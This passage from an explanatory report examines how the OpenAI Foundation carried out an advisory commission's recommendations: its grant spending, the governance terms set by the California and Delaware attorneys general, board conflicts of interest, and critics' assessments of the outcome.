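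### Health, jobs and safety

The community fund is a small part of what the Foundation plans to spend. When the restructuring went through, OpenAI committed $25 billion, with no time frame, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. In his March plan, Taylor added a target of spending at least $1 billion over the following year, some of which counts toward the $25 billion.

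The Foundation seems to have met the nearer target early, at least in commitments. It had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tax filing. The $50 million for community groups in 2026 is about 5 percent of the $1 billion.

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, more than both rounds of the People-First AI Fund combined. The money will pay for data on how drugs move through the body, records from failed drug programs and research on personalized cancer vaccines. The grants fit the commissioners' request for AI that improves health and for "advances in health and science that benefit everyone." However, they depart sharply from the commissioners' emphasis on frontline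 workers and local groups, and universities and research organizations are better placed than clinics to win them.

Jobs no longer appears among the OpenAI Foundation's stated priorities. In March, Taylor listed "jobs and economic impact" among the areas that would share the $1 billion, promised "substantial resources" and said more would follow within weeks. When the foundation restated the goal in an August recruitment post, it named AI resilience, life sciences, and civil society and philanthropy, but not jobs. Its website listed the same three programs in the autumn. The 2026 community fund also dropped economic opportunity, which falls under the commission's first pillar.

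Two other efforts involve related spending, but neither is the program for workers that Taylor described. In October the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Cities can submit proposals on several subjects, including economic mobility. In August the company itself funded 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience, which OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes.

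The OpenAI Foundation has planned more independent safety testing and research than it is known to have funded. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, with the first grants to be announced later. In August the Foundation was still looking for someone to start the grantmaking, according to its job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. The $1 billion approved by December may include some safety grants. The advertised work is technical, such as interpreting and controlling models, and would suit specialist laboratories better than the labor and human rights groups that the commissioners wanted to involve in testing.

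OpenAI has meanwhile funded independent alignment research through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. The commissioners had this kind of research in mind, but they had asked the nonprofit to fund it. The grant came instead from the company, whose own models such research may examine.

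## What the report asked on governance and accountability, and what followed

The commission's governance requests were short and general. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to accept more precise versions of several of them. The commission gave more detail on how the nonprofit should answer to communities, but OpenAI seems to have done much less in that area.

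### What the commissioners asked for

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit may have meant its report's opening chapter, "A Charter for Human-Centered AI," as a first draft of the binding values charter proposed in recommendation 1. But the chapter states ideals and contains no enforceable rules.

Under recommendation 2, the fair valuation would cover any assets "transferred to or governed by the nonprofit." The commissioners wanted the public to see the accounting, because much of the value came from people's data, labor and culture. They did not propose a method or an appraiser.

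The business would provide the guaranteed funding in recommendation 3. The commissioners also asked for an independent board, continued oversight by the attorneys general, strong conflict-of-interest rules and regular public reports.

Recommendation 10 calls for the nonprofit to create formal channels for community feedback, record how that feedback changed its decisions, and build in "mechanisms for dissent." The commissioners did not describe such a mechanism, which could be, for example, a right of appeal for rejected applicants or a community panel that publishes its disagreements. Someone at the Southern California listening session had asked for more, saying that OpenAI should support community groups "to meaningfully govern," but the recommendation instead mentions "advisory structures."

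### Whether the report called for nonprofit control

The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, presented the report as a call for a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI. That fairly reflects the commissioners' sympathies. Zingale told the reporter that AI was too important to leave to business or government alone, and that the nonprofit model made room for a "common sector" in which the public takes part.

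The commissioners called AI "too consequential" for the private sector, or any single sector, to govern alone, but they never wrote that the nonprofit must control the business. They did not mention voting rights, a share of ownership or a power to overrule the company. A nonprofit with a few seats on the company's board might satisfy their wording, and so might government regulation.

The coalition of California groups had already made much more specific demands in its April *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked Bonta to sue OpenAI and halt the restructuring. The coalition wanted him to establish the full value of the charity's assets and move them to one or more separate nonprofits with independent boards. Its model was the way regulators handled the conversion of nonprofit health organizations into businesses in the 1990s, when they made sure that independent foundations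 received the charitable money. Blue Cross of California, for example, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

The petitioners did not trust formal control, because they thought it had already failed. They argued that the nonprofit's board had the right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but that people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision reversed and the board replaced.

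OpenAI replied on 15 May that the petition's legal claims lacked "both factual and legal grounding." Its lawyers denied that employees had backed Altman for the money, and pointed out that the board had since added independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. They also detailed the nonprofit control OpenAI had promised ten days earlier. Only the nonprofit would be able to appoint the new company's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. The company would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell itself.

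Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, explained why that might not be enough. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed them. Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the company's own charter, and wanted someone independent to have the power to enforce it.

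The commissioners reported five weeks later and took up none of these proposals. On control, they asked for less than OpenAI had already offered. They were firmest about oversight by the attorneys general, which they called "a core strength and public asset" and wanted to continue after the restructuring.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring after reaching terms with California and Delaware. Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's terms are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day. Neither document mentions the commission, and Jennings had opened her review six months before the commission existed. Where the terms match the report, the most likely explanation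 is that the attorneys general and the commissioners had the same concerns.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing its mission, selling its main assets and creating other shares that can vote on directors.

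The Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent financial stake in OpenAI and still appoint the board, as Bracy, who heads the advocacy group TechEquity, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). This is useful for a charity that has to sell shares to pay for grants. But it also means that a nonprofit with no money at risk could control a very large public company, and Bracy wants the federal securities regulator to step in.

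The nonprofit's board can also choose to give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

The attorneys general got much of what Dorff and Whitmer had wanted on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member. On other questions, such as prices or advertising, the company's directors can still weigh profit against the mission.

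These safety powers go well beyond anything in the commission's report. The terms do less to provide the values charter in recommendation 1. They require the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter of 2018, but that charter is about developing artificial general intelligence, so it offers little guidance on grants or hiring.

#### Funding and valuation

The commissioners wanted the business to guarantee the nonprofit's funding "in perpetuity." OpenAI's lawyers had made a similar promise in May, when they told Bonta that charitable funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's [public benefit corporation's] revenues and profits." The final terms include no regular payment. The nonprofit has its shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's, and a right to receive staff, research and technology from the company free of charge. If the two sides disagree about how much support is reasonable,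 the nonprofit's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but it does not give the nonprofit money for grants.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the nonprofit received a fair price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition, among others, that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither the California agreement nor Jennings's announcement includes a valuation or explains how anyone reached one. The commissioners had requested both a fair valuation and a transparent accounting. The valuation may well have been fair, but the public did not get the accounting.

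Whether the nonprofit is better off under the new structure depends heavily on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The petitioners calculated that under the old structure, which capped investors' profits, the nonprofit would receive nothing for years and then no more than 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future. Its 26 percent stake is a great improvement on that. But if advanced AI earned enough for investors to reach their caps, the nonprofit would have received all further profits under the old structure, which could have been worth far more than a quarter of the company. The Foundation's right to more shares if OpenAI's value grows enormously makes up for some of this loss.

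#### Two boards with mostly the same members

The commissioners asked for a board with the "highest loyalty" to the public mission. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would protect the nonprofit's independence.

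The attorneys general only slightly reduced the overlap between the two boards. They required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers. The company's board must have an independent majority, but the board decides who counts as independent.

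In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board. He joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board meetings without voting. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the groups the commission consulted. California's wording calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment met the requirement. The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both boards.

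### How critics judged the result

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April petition, takes some credit for OpenAI's decision to remain under a nonprofit. But the coalition did not get the separate, independent charity it had asked for, and Aguilar told CalMatters that the nonprofit still operated "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees."

The coalition went back to Bonta in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and asked him to revisit the agreement in light of the evidence coming out in court (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. The valuation request is close to recommendation 2, although the coalition did not cite the commission in its press release.

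The coalition's October *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent." It called Christiano's appointment last-minute, which is a little unfair, since OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline. It also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The changed wording was in the nonprofit's tax filings, whereas the attorneys general's terms protect the mission as stated in its certificate of incorporation.

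The coalition has stronger evidence on conflicts of interest. It reported, partly from court filings, that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The coalition calls this a pattern of self-dealing. These interests are why the commissioners' request for strict conflict rules matters, though they do not by themselves show that OpenAI made a bad deal. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check how the directors handled these cases.

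Not For Private Gain (2026) published a more systematic review in September, shortly before Christiano's appointment. The review's five authors work for Encode and the legal group LASST, both of which the commission had consulted. In November 2025 the campaign had described the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. In the review, it assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as possibly broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and found it too early to judge the other two.

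The three doubtful commitments are the most important for the commission's purposes: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the free resources for the nonprofit, and the independent majority on the company's board. Not For Private Gain based its doubts about safety mainly on a serious security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. It had no information on what part, if any, the nonprofit's committee had played in the decisions leading up to it.

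There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at OpenAI had resisted. The reasons for these delays are not public. In October 2025, before this testimony, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

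Even so, the committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. When lawyers at the trial asked Taylor about safety research staff, he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." The question was about research, but his description leaves out the oversight that the attorneys general had negotiated to preserve.

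Both attorneys general have defended the terms of their agreements. Jennings said the deal followed "a long and intensive negotiation" and promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety." Bonta promised to watch the company closely, and his office announced an investigation after the July incident. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it credited the two offices with helping to strengthen its governance. The agreements give the commissioners the continuing state oversight they wanted, and the requirements are fairly demanding. OpenAI's senior managers must meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year.

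### Staffing rules and community feedback

The commissioners wanted human executives because, they said, "non-sentient agents" cannot hold the moral authority to manage a public benefit. Zingale told the Associated Press that this was a serious recommendation and "a sign of the times." Term limits for grant officers, whose length the commissioners did not set, would keep anyone from controlling the money for too long. People from community groups would also have a route into those jobs.

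The periods of community work could be spent on organizing, mutual aid or direct services. The commissioners also wanted the nonprofit to hire people from the communities that technology has harmed most, and to consider opening offices in rural, inland and tribal areas.

As of September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive. Its early senior hires include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research. Both are well qualified for their programs, but the commissioners had hoped to bring in organizers and others from outside OpenAI and professional grantmaking.

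The commissioners' proposals on community feedback included public dashboards showing where grants go and what they achieve, and a yearly report on what the nonprofit had learned and got wrong. The OpenAI Foundation's home page describes its programs and invites visitors to join a mailing list, but it has no dashboard, annual report of this kind or values charter. The foundation does publish the names of its grantees, a small part of what a dashboard would show.

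The attorneys general did secure a requirement that the company, not the nonprofit, publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain noted in September that none had yet appeared. It asked OpenAI to include how often the safety committee had used its powers and what staff the committee had. A report with those details would come close to the "evidence-based assessments" the commissioners had requested, but it would not tell communities what had become of their suggestions.

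The October terms also give community groups no formal role. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A group that objects to the nonprofit's conduct can write to Jennings or Bonta, as EyesOnOpenAI did, but it can't require them to act.

### The one-year report card

The commissioners ended their report by looking a year ahead, to July 2026. They wanted an independent author to publish a report card on OpenAI and its competitors, and suggested that it could cover five questions. In plain words, these are:

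1. Has the nonprofit adopted its mission and values charter and acted on it?
2. Has money reached civic groups and systems that give people more control over their lives?
3. Do communities take part in governing, with real consequences?
4. Has the nonprofit changed its grantmaking to share influence, support new ideas and respect human leadership?
5. Have OpenAI's competitors shown similar integrity, including toward workers whom AI displaces?

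The third question sets a higher standard than the commissioners' own recommendation, because an advisory panel that OpenAI could ignore would not meet it. The commissioners did not say who should write the report card or ask OpenAI to pay for it, and nobody appears to have published one on these five questions.

Several groups have published similar assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came out in the month the commissioners had in mind and gives letter grades to companies across the field. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. But the index measures safety practices, which the commission barely mentioned in its questions. EyesOnOpenAI's report card covers only OpenAI, and the group has opposed the restructuring from the start, so the report card is not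 the neutral assessment the commissioners wanted.

The study closest in subject may be *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute. It compares the corporate structures of leading AI companies that promise to benefit humanity, examines how the companies behave, and considers ways to enforce their promises. It appeared in November, four months after the date of the commission's report, and focuses on corporate structure rather than on grants or the role of communities.
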